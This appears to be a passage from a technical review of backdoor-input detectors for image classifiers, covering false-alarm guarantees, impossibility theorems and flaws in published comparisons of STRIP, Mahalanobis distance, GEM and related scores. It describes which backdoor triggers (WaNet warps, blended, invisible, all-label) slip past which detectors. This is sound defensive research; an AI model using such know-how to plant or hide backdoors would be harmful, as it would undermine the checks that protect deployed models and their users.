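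### The rule of Xian and colleagues

Xian and colleagues also offer a guarantee for the validation set in hand. The defender chooses a target rate α and a small probability δ that the guarantee fails, then finds the threshold λ for which

F̂(λ) = 1 − α + √(log(2/δ) / (2n))

F̂(λ) is the share of the n clean scores at or below λ, and log is the natural logarithm. The detector flags any input that scores above λ. Without the square root, the formula would be the plain percentile rule. The square root raises the threshold in case the validation scores happen to be lower than is typical for clean inputs.

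The proof uses the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality. With probability at least 1 − δ, the measured share F̂ differs from the true share by no more than the square-root term at every threshold at once. The true share of clean inputs scoring at or below λ is then at least 1 − α, so at most a share α of them scores above λ.

The theorem has three conditions:

- The validation inputs and the incoming clean inputs are independent draws from the same distribution.
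- Their scores are also independent draws from one distribution, and that distribution is continuous, so ties do not occur.
- The target rate α is larger than the square-root term.

If α is too small, the rule uses the highest clean score as the threshold, and the theorem no longer applies.

With 1,000 clean images and 95% confidence (δ = 0.05), the correction is √(3.689 / 2,000) = 0.043. Meeting a 5% target then requires F̂(λ) = 0.993, which leaves seven of the 1,000 clean scores above the threshold. A 1% target requires more than about 18,400 images to bring the correction below 0.01.

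### Getting more from the same images

Only this rule requires 18,400 images. The inequality covers all thresholds at once, but the defender uses only one, and for a single threshold the Beta distribution gives an exact answer. Suppose the threshold is the highest of n clean scores. The true false alarm rate exceeds 1% only if none of the n scores falls in the top 1% of the clean distribution, which happens with probability 0.99ⁿ. This probability drops below 0.05 at n = 299, so 299 images are enough to guarantee a false alarm rate of at most 1% with 95% confidence.

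The table compares the three rules for 1,000 clean scores. The average rate is what the defender should expect across many possible validation sets.

| Target | Rule | Threshold, counting from the highest score | Average false alarm rate | Guaranteed with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Plain percentile | 50th | 5.0% | No |
| 5% | Beta distribution | 39th | 3.9% | Yes |
| 5% | Xian and colleagues | 8th | 0.8% | Yes |
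| 1% | Plain percentile | 10th | 1.0% | No |
| 1% | Beta distribution | 5th | 0.5% | Yes |
| 1% | Xian and colleagues | 1st | 0.1% | Not by their theorem |

A higher threshold also misses more poisoned inputs. Suppose clean scores follow a standard normal distribution and poisoned scores follow the same distribution shifted up by 2.5. At each rule's average false alarm rate for the 5% target, the plain percentile catches 80% of poisoned inputs, the Beta rule 77% and the rule of Xian and colleagues 54%. For most defenders, the Beta rule is better than the rule of Xian and colleagues because it gives the same guarantee and catches many more poisoned inputs.

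Xian and colleagues report that measured false alarm rates consistently matched the upper bound for ten attacks on CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs. By their formula, the measured rates should usually have been about four percentage points below the bound, but a gap that small is hard to see on charts that run from 0 to 100%.

### Keeping the guarantee valid

For Mahalanobis distance and GEM, the condition on scores holds only if the threshold comes from images not used in the fit. If 500 of the 1,000 images go to fitting, the correction for the remaining 500 is 0.061. This is larger than 0.05, so the rule of Xian and colleagues can no longer guarantee a false alarm rate of 5%. The Beta rule still can if the threshold is set at the 17th highest score. Maximum softmax probability needs no fitting, so all 1,000 images can be used to set the threshold. For STRIP, taking the overlays from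 a separate set of images is safest.

If rounding produces tied scores, flagging only inputs that score strictly above the threshold keeps false alarms within the limit, but the detector then misses any poisoned input whose score equals the threshold.

No rule for setting the threshold can correct for a change in the clean inputs. For example, a threshold set on traffic signs photographed in summer gives no guarantee for signs covered in snow.

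### When almost every alarm is false

Even a guaranteed 5% rate can produce an unmanageable number of alarms. Suppose one input in 10,000 is poisoned and the detector catches all of them. Out of a million inputs, it raises 100 real alarms and 49,995 false ones, so only one alarm in about 500 is real. In general, the share of real alarms is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)α)

where π is the share of inputs that are poisoned, d is the detection rate and α is the false alarm rate.

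For half of the alarms to be real in this example, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.01%. Guaranteeing that rate with 95% confidence takes about 30,000 clean images if the threshold is the highest clean score. Xian and colleagues' rule would need about 184 million.

A defender who can wait to judge inputs in batches could try to control the share of false alarms directly. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* study this approach. Each input gets a p-value of (1 + c)/(n + 1), where c is the number of clean scores at least as high as its own. The standard Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then finds the largest k for which the k-th smallest p-value is at most αk/m, and flags the k inputs with the smallest p-values. Here m is the size of the batch and α is now the allowed share of false alarms.

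With 1,000 clean images, no p-value can be lower than 1/1,001. In a batch of 10,000 with α = 5%, the procedure therefore raises no alarm unless at least 200 inputs qualify together. It would almost certainly miss a single poisoned input, though it could detect an attack that put many in the same batch.

### Why the detection rate has no guarantee

These guarantees concern clean inputs, because the defender has examples of those. Xian and colleagues state that no one can prove a detection rate without assuming something about how poisoned inputs are distributed. If an attacker makes poisoned inputs score exactly like clean ones, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate catches only 5% of the poisoned inputs.

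The same statistics could limit missed attacks if the defender had poisoned examples. *When Modalities Fail to Tango* (2026), which studies models that match images with text, proves a bound on the share of poisoned pairs that its detector passes as clean. The proof requires a reference set that is statistically interchangeable with the poisoned data. The method gets this set from an earlier, coarser round of detection, so a defender checking the first suspicious input a model receives would not have one.

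Lin and colleagues instead present a theorem that guarantees detection of any trigger above a certain size. That size depends on how the model responds to the triggered input, so the defender would need the trigger to calculate it. The proof also establishes less than the theorem states, because it shows that a poisoned sample with a score low enough to be flagged must have a trigger at least that large, not that every trigger that large is flagged.

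### The no-free-lunch theorem

*On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) proves that no single detector can work against every possible backdoor. In the theorem, the detector has the full training set of N samples and exact knowledge of the clean distribution, which is more than a real defender has. The detector must decide whether the training set contains poisoned samples, and the probability that it does is one half.

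The error probability has to stay at or below α for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions whose total variation distance is at least 1 − β. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event, and it equals 1 when they do not overlap at all. If the data can take infinitely many values, the best possible α is 0.5, the same as tossing a coin. If there are |X| possible values, the detector needs

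N ≥ ½ log(2α) + √(¼ (log 2α)² + (β|X| − 1) log(1/(2α)))

Pichler and colleagues calculated this minimum for α = 0.1 and β = 0.001. CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, would need about 10³⁶⁹⁷, and a data set of black-and-white handwritten digits would need about 10¹¹⁶. Only small tabular data sets can meet the minimum, such as Iris, a set of flower measurements that needs about ten samples.

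An example shows why detection can take so many samples. Suppose clean inputs are spread evenly over all possible images, and the attacker draws poisoned inputs from a secret, random thousandth of them. The two distributions hardly overlap, but the poisoned samples look like any other random images until one appears twice. There are so many possible images that a repeat would take an astronomical number of samples. Extra clean images don't help, because the detector already has the clean distribution.

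A corollary extends the result to single inputs. If one input in 10,000 is poisoned, a detector that never raises an alarm is wrong 0.01% of the time. For data with infinitely many possible values, no detector can guarantee a lower error rate than that against every attack.

The theorem does not rule out detectors that work against particular attacks, as Pichler and colleagues acknowledge. It covers every possible clean distribution, including ones that look nothing like photographs, and it assumes the attacker can choose the worst case for the detector. Pichler and colleagues conclude that a detector has to make assumptions about the attack or the data. The four detectors already do. STRIP, for example, assumes that a trigger survives blending. The guarantees on false alarms still hold under the theorem because they depend only on clean inputs.

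*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can detect the trigger as it arrives if the attacker has less freedom and the model belongs to a sufficiently simple class of functions. The attacker's method must work for a randomly chosen trigger, and the modified function must behave normally almost everywhere else. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class, an efficient defence also exists. This result about classes of functions does not establish whether any of the four scores would succeed on a large neural network.

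### Testing on clean models

Pichler and colleagues also complain that almost all defences are tested only on backdoored models, so their false alarm rates on clean models are unknown. The whole-model scanner in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates the risk. Its threshold was the highest score among held-out clean models, but in a further test it flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling the weight changes removed both false alarms, but the original false alarm rate had been measured only on models trained in one way.

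This problem affects a detector of poisoned inputs less if the defender sets a new threshold for each model, because the proofs above hold whether or not the model has a backdoor. They don't cover a threshold copied from another model.

### Three-sigma and percentile thresholds in DetectViT

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DetectViT*, tested how much the choice of threshold matters in practice. DetectViT is a detector for vision transformers, which are image models with many attention heads that each give different weights to parts of the image. It flags an input if the heads' weights are unusually similar, or if some heads concentrate their weight on a much smaller area than others. The comparison didn't include any of the four detectors in this report, but its lessons about thresholds apply to them too.

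Each of DetectViT's two scores has its own threshold, normally the score's mean plus three standard deviations over 128 calibration images. The researchers compared this with the 99th percentile of the same scores on four attacks. The calibration images came from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, not from the models' test data.

| Attack | Caught, three-sigma | False alarms, three-sigma | Caught, 99th percentile | False alarms, 99th percentile |
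|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadViT | 100% | 1.58% | 100% | 4.29% |
| TrojViT | 90.8% | 5.94% | 89.4% | 5.14% |
| BadCLIP | 100% | 0.17% | 100% | 0.52% |
| BadVision | 96% | 3.00% | 97% | 6.32% |

Huang and colleagues take the three-sigma rule's lower false alarm rates on three of the four attacks as support for it, but the rule should produce fewer false alarms than the 99th percentile because its target is stricter. If scores follow a bell curve, three standard deviations allow about 0.15% false alarms per score, while the 99th percentile allows 1%. With 128 images, the 99th percentile also depends on just the few highest scores.

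More importantly, both rules missed their targets by a wide margin. Two scores with a target of 0.15% false alarms each should give at most 0.3% together, but the measured rate was as high as 5.94%. The shape of the score distribution explains little of this gap. Even for TrojViT, where the scores were least like a bell curve, fewer than 1% of clean test images had scores more than three standard deviations from their own mean. The likelier cause is that wildlife photographs score differently from the images the model was tested on.

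Results with different calibration images support this explanation. Across seven sources and two sample sizes, the false alarm rate ranged from 0.16% to 20.33%. For TrojViT with 128 images, it ranged from 3.66% with photographs of flowers to 13.73% with PASCAL VOC, a set of everyday scenes. Huang and colleagues call the method robust to the choice of source, and it caught at least 88.6% of poisoned inputs in every case. But the choice of source could still nearly quadruple the number of false alarms someone has to investigate.

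### Imbalanced classes

A threshold can also fail when some classes are much rarer than others in the training data. Lin and colleagues tested their own method, RPP, and 12 existing defences on versions of CIFAR-10 in which one class had more images than each of the other nine. The imbalance ratio is the size of the largest class divided by that of the smallest. They used ten attacks, each with a success rate above 90%.

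Of the four detectors, only STRIP appears in the comparison. The table gives its results for the BadNets patch and its averages over all ten attacks.

| Imbalance ratio | BadNets caught | BadNets false alarms | Average caught | Average false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (balanced) | 98.5% | 10.3% | 57.1% | 16.6% |
| 2 | 90.2% | 18.9% | 51.2% | 20.4% |
| 10 | 63.4% | 19.7% | 36.3% | 21.6% |
| 100 | 49.5% | 22.4% | 24.3% | 21.0% |
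| 200 | 18.6% | 20.1% | 10.4% | 19.2% |

At a ratio of 200, STRIP flagged clean samples more often than poisoned ones. Lin and colleagues suggest that clean samples from rare classes have low entropy, which raises false alarms. That fits the increase in false alarms between ratios of 1 and 2, but at higher ratios the false alarm rate barely changed while detection fell sharply. STRIP's false alarm rate was also well above 5% on balanced data, so a threshold strict enough to keep it at 5% would have caught even fewer poisoned samples.

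These tests searched training data for poisoned samples, so they are only indirect evidence about inputs to a deployed model. Other defences also detected BadNets less often as the ratio rose from 1 to 200. IBD-PSC's detection rate fell from 99.4% to 51.7%, and RPP's fell from 98.5% to 83.3%. Lin and colleagues attribute this to statistics dominated by the largest class. Mahalanobis distance and GEM may have the same weakness because they rely on class means and a shared covariance matrix.

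RPP measures how much a model's predictions change when random noise is added to a sample, and sets its threshold by the conformal method. With a 5% target and 100 calibration images, its false alarm rate reached 24.9%, while chance alone would rarely take it above about 11%. The rate still reached 23.0% when the calibration images had the same imbalance as the training data. One possible reason is that RPP's model had trained on the samples under inspection but not on the calibration images, so its predictions changed less for those samples. That would break the condition that both sets of scores come from the same distribution.

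Even a valid 5% guarantee limits only the average false alarm rate over all clean inputs. If a rare traffic sign makes up 1% of them, the detector could flag every one and still meet the target. The defender can prevent this by setting a separate threshold for each predicted class, but a 5% guarantee with 95% confidence then needs at least 59 clean images per class, or 2,537 for the 43 German traffic signs.

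## Reading the published test of all four detectors

Only one published experiment compares maximum softmax probability, STRIP, Mahalanobis distance and GEM on poisoned inputs. Fu and colleagues ran it for their 2022 paper on the overlap index and included a classifier of their own. The 91.6% detection rate reported for GEM, the highest of the five methods, is almost certainly wrong.

### Twelve backdoors and ten clean images per class

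The test covers twelve backdoors on five image data sets:

- MNIST digits: two simple fixed patterns, and an all-label attack, in which each class has its own target class.
- CIFAR-10 photographs: WaNet image warping, and two combination triggers, which need two shapes to appear together.
- German traffic signs (GTSRB): WaNet, a photo filter, and a patch whose position varies.
- YouTube Face, with 1,283 people as the classes: sunglasses and lipstick.
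- A 200-class subset of ImageNet: an invisible sample-specific trigger.

For each backdoor, the defender had ten clean images per class. This came to 100 images each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, 430 for the traffic signs, 2,000 for the ImageNet subset and 12,830 for the faces. Fu and colleagues trained the backdoored models themselves and tuned each competing method "to ensure their best performance". If they judged that performance on poisoned inputs, the competing methods benefited from information a real defender would not have.

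They also say that they compared the methods, including STRIP, "in the feature space". This is puzzling, because STRIP normally blends images and uses the model's output probabilities. If they blended feature vectors instead, their results are little evidence of how STRIP performs as defenders use it. It seems more likely that they used the ordinary method. A year later, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) described STRIP as blending images and needing only the logits, in *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, and their results for it followed a similar pattern.

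### The overlap classifier

The test was built to support a classifier based on the overlap index, the area shared by two probability density curves. The index is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. If two distributions overlap heavily, their means must be close together, and similar shares of each must lie within any given distance of the origin. Fu and colleagues turned this into an upper bound on the overlap, then used the bound to score a single input:

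s(x) = 1 − ‖f(x) − μ‖ / (2R) − max_j [(R − r_j) / (2R)] × |g_j(x) − q_j|

Here f(x) is the input's feature vector, μ is the mean of the clean features, and R is the length of the longest feature vector, including the input's. The r_j are 50 evenly spaced lengths up to R. For each one, g_j(x) is 1 if the input's feature vector has length at most r_j and 0 otherwise, and q_j is the share of clean inputs for which g_j is 1. A low score is suspicious.

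Suppose an input's features have length 10, the greatest of all, and lie 7 units from the clean mean, while 90% of clean inputs have features no longer than 5. The first amount subtracted is 7/20 = 0.35. For the second, length 5 gives (5/20) × 0.9 = 0.225. If no other length gives a larger value, the score is 1 − 0.35 − 0.225 = 0.425.

The method does not invert a covariance matrix, so it works where Mahalanobis distance and GEM can fail. However, its bound applies to whole distributions and does not guarantee detection of individual inputs. A later version of the work, *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Overlap Index* (Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2024), reports that the method becomes less effective when both groups of features are shifted to the origin.

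### An impossible pair of averages

The table gives the published averages. AUPR is the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots the share of alarms that are correct against the share of poisoned inputs caught.

| Method | Detection rate at 5% false alarms | AUROC | AUPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 39.60% | 0.703 | 0.688 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 56.97% | 0.759 | 0.764 |
| GEM | 91.57% | 0.581 | 0.759 |
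| Maximum softmax probability | 39.24% | 0.549 | 0.605 |
| Overlap classifier | 89.40% | 0.967 | 0.954 |

GEM's first two figures, an AUROC of 0.581 and a detection rate of 91.57% at 5% false alarms, cannot both be right. AUROC must be at least 0.95 times the detection rate at 5% false alarms, which here is 0.87.

GEM and Mahalanobis distance have very similar formulas, so they should also perform almost the same, as they did in out-of-distribution tests. In this backdoor test, GEM's detection rate is 35 percentage points higher, but its AUROC is 0.18 lower.

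The results for individual triggers show where the problem lies. Each cell gives the detection rate at 5% false alarms, then the AUROC.

| Data set and trigger | STRIP | Mahalanobis distance | GEM | Maximum softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, all-label | 2.6%, 0.447 | 50.8%, 0.908 | 100%, 0.504 | 100%, 0.500 |
| MNIST, first fixed pattern | 98.9%, 0.973 | 99.9%, 0.975 | 100%, 0.540 | 5.1%, 0.516 |
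| MNIST, second fixed pattern | 67.5%, 0.937 | 35.2%, 0.786 | 100%, 0.535 | 14.7%, 0.581 |
| CIFAR-10, first combination | 35.7%, 0.830 | 100%, 0.975 | 100%, 0.500 | 4.4%, 0.492 |
| CIFAR-10, second combination | 27.9%, 0.688 | 100%, 0.975 | 100%, 0.500 | 0.0%, 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 0.1%, 0.350 | 20.4%, 0.506 | 22.9%, 0.578 | 100%, 0.500 |
| GTSRB, moving patch | 54.0%, about 0.92 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
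| GTSRB, photo filter | 7.3%, 0.389 | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| GTSRB, WaNet | 1.2%, 0.363 | 0.5%, 0.545 | 100%, 0.500 | 100%, 0.500 |
| YouTube Face, sunglasses | 83.0%, 0.948 | 71.6%, 0.944 | 98.6%, 0.843 | 13.1%, 0.666 |
| YouTube Face, lipstick | 90.1%, 0.932 | 90.9%, 0.933 | 94.2%, 0.808 | 3.7%, 0.501 |
| ImageNet subset, invisible | 7.0%, 0.663 | 0.5%, 0.048 | 100%, 0.500 | 51.4%, 0.936 |

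The value of 0.92 for STRIP on the moving patch corrects the paper's 0.073, which was apparently copied from the detection rate in the photo-filter row. The published average is consistent only with a value of about 0.92.

GEM fails the check on nine of the ten triggers it was tested on. The exception is WaNet on CIFAR-10, where GEM's results are fairly close to Mahalanobis distance's. Fu and colleagues write that the competing methods performed poorly on WaNet, invisible and all-label triggers. Their description fits GEM's AUROCs but contradicts its detection rates, which are 100% for the all-label trigger, the invisible trigger and WaNet on traffic signs.

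### Tied scores are the likeliest cause

Missing results do not explain the contradiction between GEM's average detection rate of 91.57% and its average AUROC of 0.581. Mahalanobis distance and GEM produced no results for two traffic-sign triggers because some features were linearly dependent. But both of GEM's averages cover the same ten remaining triggers, and averaging the results for those triggers reproduces both figures. Comparing either detector's averages with STRIP's is slightly unfair because STRIP's cover all twelve triggers. On the ten shared triggers, STRIP's detection rate averages 41.4% and its AUROC 0.713.

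A reversed sign also fails to explain why GEM's AUROC values cluster around 0.50. A detector that catches every poisoned input at a 5% false-alarm rate has an AUROC of at least 0.95, so computing the AUROC with the wrong sign would give 0.05 or less.

On four triggers, GEM has a detection rate of 100% but an AUROC of 0.500. Tied scores, such as GEM scores that all round to minus infinity, produce exactly this pattern and can make a detector appear to catch every poisoned input.

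The other results are consistent with partial ties, in which all poisoned inputs and a proportion a of the clean ones share the most suspicious score, and the remaining clean inputs look less suspicious. The AUROC is then 1 − a/2. GEM's AUROCs of 0.504, 0.535 and 0.540 on MNIST give a = 99%, 93% and 92%, which would be the real false alarm rates. By a similar calculation, the real rate for the two face triggers would be about 30%.

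The AUPR figures are another way to check whether the scores were tied. When all scores are tied and half the inputs are poisoned, the only available threshold flags every input, and half the alarms are correct. Software often adds a starting point where nothing is caught and precision is 1, then draws a straight line between the two points, which gives an area of 0.75. On the four triggers where GEM's AUROC was exactly 0.500, its AUPR was 0.763, 0.679, 0.752 and 0.753, all close to 0.75 except the second. On WaNet traffic signs, GEM and maximum softmax probability also have the same AUPR to four decimal places, 0.7523, which would be very unlikely if both detectors were working.

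The ties may occur because GEM's exponentials round to zero when distances are large, and fitting a covariance matrix to ten images per class tends to inflate distances, but this is conjecture. The same explanation could account for why GEM worked in the out-of-distribution test by Fu and colleagues, which used a network whose last convolutional layer had 128 channels. Averaging each channel over the image would leave 128 features, few enough that many squared distances might stay below about 208, the limit above which the exponentials round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic.

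Rerunning the test with log-sum-exp and counting the distinct scores would settle the matter. Until then, the best estimate of GEM's performance on these backdoors is Mahalanobis distance's result, a detection rate of about 57% and an AUROC of about 0.76.

### Problems with the softmax results

Maximum softmax probability also shows signs of tied scores on three triggers, where its detection rate is 100% but its AUROC is 0.500. Its averages pass the consistency check only because its detection rates on most other triggers are low. Counting the three tied results as 0% detection lowers its average detection rate from 39% to 9%.

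The two failures on traffic signs are also odd. The paper attributes them to dependent features, but maximum softmax probability needs no covariance matrix and should have run normally. Fu and colleagues may have calculated the softmax from the Gaussian distances to the class means instead of from the network's logits. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* writes the softmax in that form in its theory, and in the 2024 version Fu and colleagues list maximum softmax probability among the methods that assume Gaussian features.

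This would also explain the ties. If every input were much closer to one class mean than to the others, every top probability would round to exactly 1. This is a conjecture, but if it is right, these results do not describe the ordinary baseline. They are weak evidence about how confidently a backdoored network classifies poisoned inputs.

### Limits on AUPR and AUROC

The AUPR results don't make the comparison reliable either. A detector that gave every input the same score would get an AUPR of about 0.75, so the closeness of GEM's average (0.759) to that of Mahalanobis distance (0.764) is weak evidence of the agreement that theory predicts.

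Some AUPR values also seem impossible. Fu and colleagues state that the test sets contain equal numbers of clean and poisoned inputs. The lowest possible AUPR on such a set, from a perfectly reversed ranking, is about 0.31 under the standard calculation. Yet the table lists 0.123 for Mahalanobis distance on the invisible trigger and 0.181 for maximum softmax probability on the second combination trigger. Either the test sets were not balanced or the calculation was faulty.

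A smaller problem is that no AUROC exceeds 0.975, even when a method caught every poisoned input. A curve that rises in a straight line from zero to 100% detection at 5% false alarms and then stays flat has an area of 0.975, so Fu and colleagues probably did not measure detection at false alarm rates between zero and 5%. This changes an AUROC by at most 0.025, but it means the results don't show whether any detector would work at a 1% false alarm rate.

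### What STRIP and Mahalanobis distance caught

The results for STRIP and Mahalanobis distance show no sign of tied scores and, apart from STRIP's misprinted AUROC, pass the consistency check. These results are the most useful part of the test for comparing the four detectors.

STRIP did best on fixed patterns and on objects worn on the face. It caught 98.9% of inputs with the first MNIST pattern, 90.1% with lipstick and 83.0% with sunglasses. It caught only about half of inputs with a moving patch, although it ranked most of them as more suspicious than clean inputs (AUROC about 0.92).

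On the all-label, photo-filter and WaNet triggers, STRIP's AUROC was between 0.35 and 0.45, so poisoned inputs tended to have higher entropy than clean ones. The all-label result makes sense because the target class depends on the original class. Blending in another image obscures the original class, which makes the model uncertain about the target even if the trigger survives. The photo filter and WaNet's slight warp affect the whole image, and blending may destroy these triggers.

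Mahalanobis distance caught every input with a combination trigger, while STRIP caught only 28% to 36%. Mahalanobis distance also caught 99.9% of inputs with the first MNIST pattern and 90.9% with lipstick. But it caught 35.2% of inputs with the second MNIST pattern, about half as many as STRIP, and did little better than chance at ranking inputs with WaNet triggers.

The two detectors therefore have partly different weaknesses. Flagging every input that either one flags would catch an average of at least 62% of poisoned inputs across the ten shared triggers, compared with 57% for Mahalanobis distance alone. But the false alarm rate could reach 10%, and both detectors would still miss nearly all inputs with the WaNet trigger on traffic signs.

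The strangest result was for the invisible trigger. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.048, so poisoned inputs almost always looked more normal than clean ones. On the same trigger, maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0.936 and the overlap classifier caught every poisoned input. The Mahalanobis score may have had the wrong sign for this one trigger. Or the trigger may have produced unusually short feature vectors, which can lead to small Mahalanobis distances and low confidence. The overlap classifier could also detect these vectors because it measures length directly.

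The overlap classifier did worst on CIFAR-10 with WaNet, where it caught 37.9% of poisoned inputs. It caught at least 73% with each of the other triggers. Its figures pass the consistency check, except for another likely misprint in the moving-patch row. But its developers ran the test, and the errors in the GEM results suggest that they did not check every competing method closely.

### Later papers by the same team

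The 2024 version repeats the averages and the results for each trigger, including GEM's contradictory figures and the moving-patch misprint. Fu and colleagues added new methods to their out-of-distribution tests but did not correct the backdoor table. The two papers therefore count as one test, and the second doesn't make GEM's detection rate more credible.

A separate test in the 2023 paper also included all four detectors. It covered 15 triggers on the same five data sets, and the defender had at most 130 clean images, even for YouTube Face, which has 1,283 people. Fu and colleagues found that GEM and maximum softmax probability performed close to Mahalanobis distance, so of the three they printed only the Mahalanobis results. Theory predicts similar results for GEM and Mahalanobis distance, but this is hard to reconcile with the 35-point lead in the 2022 table.

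The paper reports low accuracy for Mahalanobis distance and attributes this to the small number of clean images and the large number of features. With 130 images, the defender could not have one example of each person in the face data set, and so could not calculate most of the class means.

STRIP's results were similar in the two tests. Its four lowest AUROCs in 2023 were for the same triggers as before: 0.402 for the photo filter, 0.424 for WaNet on traffic signs, 0.457 for the all-label attack and 0.510 for WaNet on CIFAR-10. It again did well on sunglasses (0.918) and lipstick (0.881).

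Other results changed more. The AUROC for the invisible trigger rose from 0.663 in 2022 to 0.875 in 2023. The 2022 test had two combination triggers, with AUROCs of 0.830 and 0.688, and the 2023 test had one, with an AUROC of 0.967. Because two tests by the same team differed this much, any single result for a trigger is probably best treated as a rough guide. A non-exhaustive search found no test of all four detectors by anyone else.

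## Testing the detectors against each kind of attack

Xian and colleagues provide the most useful comparison by attack type. They ran ten backdoor attacks on both CIFAR-10 and the German traffic sign dataset, and tested STRIP and their own shrunk-covariance Mahalanobis score (SCM), but not maximum softmax probability or GEM. They also tested a detector based on the Euclidean distance between features, which helps to show what the covariance matrix adds to SCM.

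The researchers built the backdoored models with public attack software at its default settings and averaged ten runs of each test. The models classified more than 93% of clean images correctly. Each trigger worked on more than 98% of images, except SIG and Adaptive Blend, which worked on about 80%. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, then on traffic signs.

| Attack | STRIP | Euclidean distance | SCM |
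|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets (patch) | 1.0, 0.99 | 1.0, 0.97 | 1.0, 0.99 |
| Blended | 0.61, 0.80 | 0.86, 0.69 | 0.96, 0.90 |
| TrojanNN | 0.55, 0.50 | 0.90, 0.90 | 0.99, 0.99 |
| SIG (stripes) | 0.72, 0.41 | 0.51, 0.32 | 0.97, 0.76 |
| Dynamic | 0.84, 0.99 | 0.99, 0.99 | 1.0, 0.99 |
| SSBA | 0.68, 0.80 | 0.67, 0.22 | 0.97, 0.99 |
| WaNet (warping) | 0.39, 0.54 | 0.41, 0.31 | 0.93, 0.99 |
| TaCT (source-specific) | 0.68, 0.51 | 0.45, 0.55 | 0.92, 0.71 |
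| Adaptive Blend | 0.69, 0.72 | 0.84, 0.88 | 0.96, 0.99 |
| Adaptive Patch | 0.76, 0.33 | 0.85, 0.56 | 0.98, 0.87 |
| **Average** | **0.69, 0.66** | **0.75, 0.64** | **0.97, 0.92** |

SCM had the best or joint best result in every row. But its developers ran the test, and no other experiment in this section includes SCM.

AUROC alone doesn't determine what share of poisoned inputs a detector would catch, but a defender can roughly estimate it by assuming that clean and poisoned scores both follow bell curves with the same spread. At a 5% false alarm rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.99 would then catch 95% of poisoned inputs, compared with 67% at 0.93, 48% at 0.87 and 19% at 0.71. By this estimate, SCM would miss about four in five TaCT inputs on traffic signs, even though it did much better than STRIP.

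STRIP's results were just as uneven in Lin and colleagues' test of ten attacks. With balanced classes, it caught 84% to 99% of poisoned samples for five attacks, but less than half for the other five. For one attack it caught none, but it also flagged only 0.8% of clean samples, so its threshold was probably too strict. IBD-PSC, another detector, which scales up some of the model's parameters, caught at least 69% of poisoned samples for every attack, including 93% for the one where STRIP caught none.

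### Reversed rankings and the 300% claim

STRIP's AUROC of 0.39 for WaNet on CIFAR-10 means poisoned images usually looked less suspicious than clean ones. Flagging high entropy instead of low entropy would raise the AUROC to 0.61 but lower the AUROC for BadNets from 1.0 to 0.

Results below 0.5 also make percentage improvements misleading. Xian and colleagues claim that SCM improves on STRIP's AUROC by "up to 300%" against adaptive attacks. The largest gap in their table is for Adaptive Patch on traffic signs, where SCM scored 0.87 and STRIP 0.33, an improvement of 164%. For a 300% improvement, STRIP would have to score 0.25 or less, and its lowest result was 0.33. SCM did improve on some feature-based detectors by more than 300%. Against WaNet on traffic signs, it scored 0.99, while a detector based on mean absolute deviation scored 0.21.

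The 300% claim may come from two swapped numbers. With the shrinkage setting (β) at 0.5, the table gives SCM 0.99 for Adaptive Blend on traffic signs and 0.87 for Adaptive Patch. In the paper's appendix, Adaptive Patch has the higher scores. As β rises from 0.3 to 0.6, the AUROC falls from 0.999 to 0.992 for Adaptive Patch and from 0.933 to 0.862 for Adaptive Blend. If SCM's two values are swapped in the table, SCM scored 0.99 for Adaptive Patch, three times STRIP's 0.33. That is a 200% improvement, though someone could loosely describe it as 300%.

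Readers would learn little even from a correct percentage. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so one detector can improve on another's AUROC by more than 100% only if the other did worse than chance.

### Patches and other fixed patterns

All three detectors in the table caught the BadNets patch almost perfectly.

An independent test gives similar results for patches. In *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations*, Li, Xiang and colleagues (2023) ran STRIP on CIFAR-10 with a false alarm rate of 15%, three times the usual 5%. STRIP caught 96% of images with a small random patch, 85% with a single altered pixel and 68% with a faint chessboard pattern. The chessboard result adds to the evidence that blending can hide faint triggers.

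Li and colleagues say STRIP does badly on triggers people cannot see. Their results only partly support this, because STRIP caught more than 99% of images with each of two triggers they describe as invisible. STRIP's success depends more on whether the model still responds to the trigger when the image is blended with another than on whether a person can see it.

The **Blended** attack uses a faint picture over the whole image as its trigger, so STRIP's overlay interferes with it everywhere. STRIP had an AUROC of only 0.61 on CIFAR-10, although it detected a full-image cartoon trigger in the original tests by Gao and colleagues. The strength of the trigger or of the blend may explain the difference. SCM had an AUROC of 0.96 because it does not alter the input.

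**TrojanNN.** STRIP did no better than chance on traffic signs and barely better on CIFAR-10. Xian and colleagues do not explain this result, which is surprising because the attack uses a fixed pattern that strongly excites certain neurons. That excitation should make the attack easy to detect in the features, and SCM scored 0.99 on both data sets.

**SIG.** These stripes worked on only about 80% of images, and the failures could lower a detector's score. If the other 20% looked just like clean images, a detector that ranked every successful attack as more suspicious than every clean image would have an AUROC of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90. Failed triggers therefore can't fully explain STRIP's scores of 0.72 and 0.41. SCM scored 0.97 on CIFAR-10, above this limit, so it probably also detected many striped images that the model still classified correctly. On traffic signs it scored only 0.76,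 and its score fell from 0.83 to 0.71 as the shrinkage setting β rose from 0.3 to 0.6.

### Warped images

WaNet's slight warp may not survive blending, because STRIP lays a second image with unbent lines on top.

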